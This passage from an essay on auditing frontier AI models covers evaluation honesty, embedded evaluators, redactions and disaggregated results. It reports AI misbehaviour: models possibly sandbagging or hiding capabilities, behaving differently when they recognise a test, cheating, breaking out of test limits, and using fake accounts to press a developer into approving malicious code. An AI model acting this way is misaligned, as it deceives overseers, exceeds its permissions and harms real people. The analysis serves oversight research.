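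Developers could give every result an identifier that covers the model, its safeguards, its tools and its reasoning settings, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one no longer holds, because it can become misleading within days or weeks. METR already does something similar when it reviews documents. When Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately, listed the differences between its two reviews, and promised another review if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinions.

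### Not trying hard enough

Face recognition vendors wanted their software to perform as well as possible in NIST's test. A frontier developer may prefer a low score on a biological weapons test, because a high one could oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. It can get a low score without cheating, by allowing few attempts, supplying poor tools or counting refusals as inability. The nearest precedent is the 2023 police test of NEC's software, which found no significant racial difference at the default setting but was too small to rule one out.

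The model may also deliberately underperform. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

Readers can't judge a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried to raise it. Suppose a model solves 8% of a set of hacking tasks with one hour of computing, 16% with ten hours and 24% with a hundred. A report that gave only the first figure would make the model look weak. Even 24% is probably not its limit, because the score was still rising by eight points with each tenfold increase in computing time. Testers can't prove that more effort wouldn't raise the score further, but they can publish the computing time, the number of attempts, the tools, any extra training and the scores at each level of effort, so that readers can see whether the improvement had stopped.

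### Changing the limit after the result

British police chiefs raised the match threshold on their search software after a test found bias, then returned it to its old level a month later. Frontier developers can similarly reverse a stricter limit when their own policies set it.

In the August report, Anthropic said it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Updating a threshold doesn't necessarily loosen it, and outsiders can at least examine a published change. They may still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

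Such disagreements are likely whenever a measurement is uncertain and close to the limit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a separate METR assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. On an index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards once the speed of progress doubles. A company that acts only when the central estimate passes 2 would not add the safeguards, while one that acts unless it can rule out 2 would. If the policy doesn't specify which rule applies, the company will have to choose after seeing the result, when it knows which rule is more convenient.

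Developers also need to decide in advance how they will respond to evaluation results. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

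Some flexibility is useful, because a limit based on an early guess may turn out to be too high or too low. But outsiders need a way to tell whether a company changed a limit to correct it or to excuse a bad result. For a year or so after each change, the company could report its models' results against both the old limit and the new one, so that readers could see whether the change had turned a failure into a pass.

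### What overseers don't see

Britain's data protection regulator learned about the bias in the police search software more than a year after police chiefs did. The public had a milder version of this problem with Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public statement that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

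The public statement agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Readers found this out only because an outside evaluator had access to both versions.

Sharing records with outsiders can also expose honest mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

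Developers could register each planned evaluation with a regulator or auditor before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that a missing result would be noticeable. When a report contains confidential information, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

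Someone outside the company has to check that it followed these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly as much access as an employee.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and a workspace. METR publishes its own findings, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions.

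In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request that publication be delayed.

Companies had more control under earlier arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic made no redactions. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said this had not altered its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

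| Arrangement | What the company provides | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Access to the model, with and without safeguards | Approval required |
| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal report | Veto and redaction |
| METR inside Anthropic | Employee-like access, workspace, free tokens | Redaction, no veto |
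| Accenture inside Anthropic | Payment and narrower access | More than over METR |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access within an agreed scope | Redaction, requests for delay |

In all five cases the company decided whom to let in, but the financial terms differed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of the pace of progress, according to Bot Mutiny, though it used free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model. METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. Accenture is less financially independent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports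 that view.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic's pace of progress, which is a small team for a company of that size.

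In its published findings, METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, which is evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. The objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. An AI company that can end an evaluator's access can make the evaluator cautious even without a veto.

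Redactions could also be broader in practice than on paper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

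Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on the central question. They had more information in a March review, in which METR (2026) assessed each of five redactions and judged that publishing the passages would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk. A second evaluator or a government body with the full text could check such judgements without revealing secrets. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Readers depend less on the first team's independence if a different team can repeat its test.

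Requests to delay publishing a finding need a time limit. If a developer replaces its models every few months, a finding that appears half a year late may describe a model that nobody uses anymore.

### When a model recognises the test

A face recognition algorithm compares two faces the same way whether the photographs come from NIST or a border gate. But language models can notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible company or a temptation that seems too convenient. How much these signs distort a propensity evaluation depends on how often the model notices them.

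Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate b in the rest:

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test (a = 0) and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise (b = 1%), a developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.7% when the model recognises 30% of tests (r = 30%) and 0.1% when it recognises 90%. The developer would report a sevenfold improvement even though b, the rate that matters to customers, had not changed.

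Developers' own reports suggest that models often recognise that they are being tested, and increasingly so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that awareness of being in a test had influenced a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, the company offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

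The uncertainty has already caused a disagreement about real results. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the total at nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

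Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they recognized the evaluation. Customers should also benefit from better training, but an improvement that depends on the model recognizing a test could disappear in use.

A model could also behave worse if it believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed separately, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had a connection. A model may attack targets more freely if it believes they are imaginary, in which case a test would overstate the danger.

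Even an evaluation that finds no misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and learned of other misbehaviour from OpenAI, but was somewhat reassured that testers had detected it. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection.

One response is to make tests more realistic. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method that replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to a model it has not yet released. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that the company found this improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise an evaluation. The method probably works best for everyday misbehaviour, because past conversations will contain few situations in which a model could do something catastrophic.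 Testers still have to invent those situations.

Testers can also run versions of the same scenario that differ in how obviously artificial they are, and compare the results. This is better than comparing transcripts in which a model noticed the test with those in which it didn't, because the two sets may contain different kinds of scenario. Developers can spoil such comparisons by penalising a model for mentioning its suspicions, which could teach it to hide them. METR praised OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, partly because this puts less pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

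### Breaking down frontier results

Disaggregated evaluation can reveal problems that none of the other remedies would. Suppose testers put two models through 10,000 scenarios, in ten equal classes, and each model misbehaves ten times:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (for example, tasks the model can't finish) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Each of the other nine classes | 0 in 1,000 (0%) | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
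| Overall | 0.1% | 0.1% |

X and Y have the same overall rate, but a customer whose work is all class 1 would see ten times as much misbehaviour from X as from Y. If class 1 made up half of all use, X's overall rate in practice would be 0.5%. The pattern is very unlikely to be chance, because if X's failures were independent and equally likely in every class, the probability that all ten would fall in a single class is one in a billion.

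The zeros should be read with more caution, because a class with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, three times the overall average. A fair report would therefore give the number of trials in each class as well as the rate.

Kelly and colleagues provide a real example, though their benchmark measures reliability on simple tasks, not misbehaviour. They organised the questions into 136 groups of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, the average for those five fell to 86%.

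If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a minority of the groups. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A customer could use the models more confidently for text than for reading images, but couldn't learn this from the 97% figure alone.

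The results aren't failure rates for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a panel had already got wrong. People also found the questions less trivial than the benchmark's name suggests. They gave wrong answers to the original questions, from which the variants were made, about 9% of the time.

The right measure depends on what testers are looking for. Consistency matters for safeguards and honesty, because one failure may be enough to cause harm. If a safeguard stops 99% of independent attempts to get round it, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For dangerous capabilities, the best result from many attempts is more informative than the average, since an attacker can discard the failures.

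Frontier developers could report results separately by hazard, language, testing effort and scenario. Separate results for each hazard would keep a model's weakness in biology from hiding its strength in hacking. Safeguards trained mostly on English may fail more often in other languages. Results at several levels of effort would show whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort in testing. Developers could also test versions of the same scenario that differ in how obviously artificial they are.

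Combinations of categories matter as well, as *Gender Shades* showed for darker-skinned women. A safeguard might do well on average for every hazard and in every language, yet fail on one hazard in one language. But ten hazards, 20 languages, three levels of effort and ten classes of scenario make 6,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below about 0.1% in each combination would take roughly 3,000 trials with no failures, or 18 million trials in all. That might be feasible for automated tests of safeguards or honesty, but not for tests that need a biologist to judge each answer. Testers will have to choose the combinations that matter most.

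The classes of scenarios also need to be chosen before anyone sees the results. Corsight could advertise equal false match rates because it compared only some of NIST's groups. A developer could similarly hide a class where its model performs badly by merging it with a large class where the model performs well. An outside evaluator who sets the classes in advance would prevent this.

Publishing a table of safeguard failures by hazard and language would show attackers the weakest combination. It could also encourage a developer to fix the published classes and neglect everything else, much as some companies fixed their gender classifiers but not their age estimates. A developer could instead publish the failure rate for its worst class without naming the class, give evaluators and regulators the full table, and name the class once it has fixed the problem. A breakdown of deception does not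 need this secrecy, because a customer who knows that a model often misreports failed tasks can check those reports.
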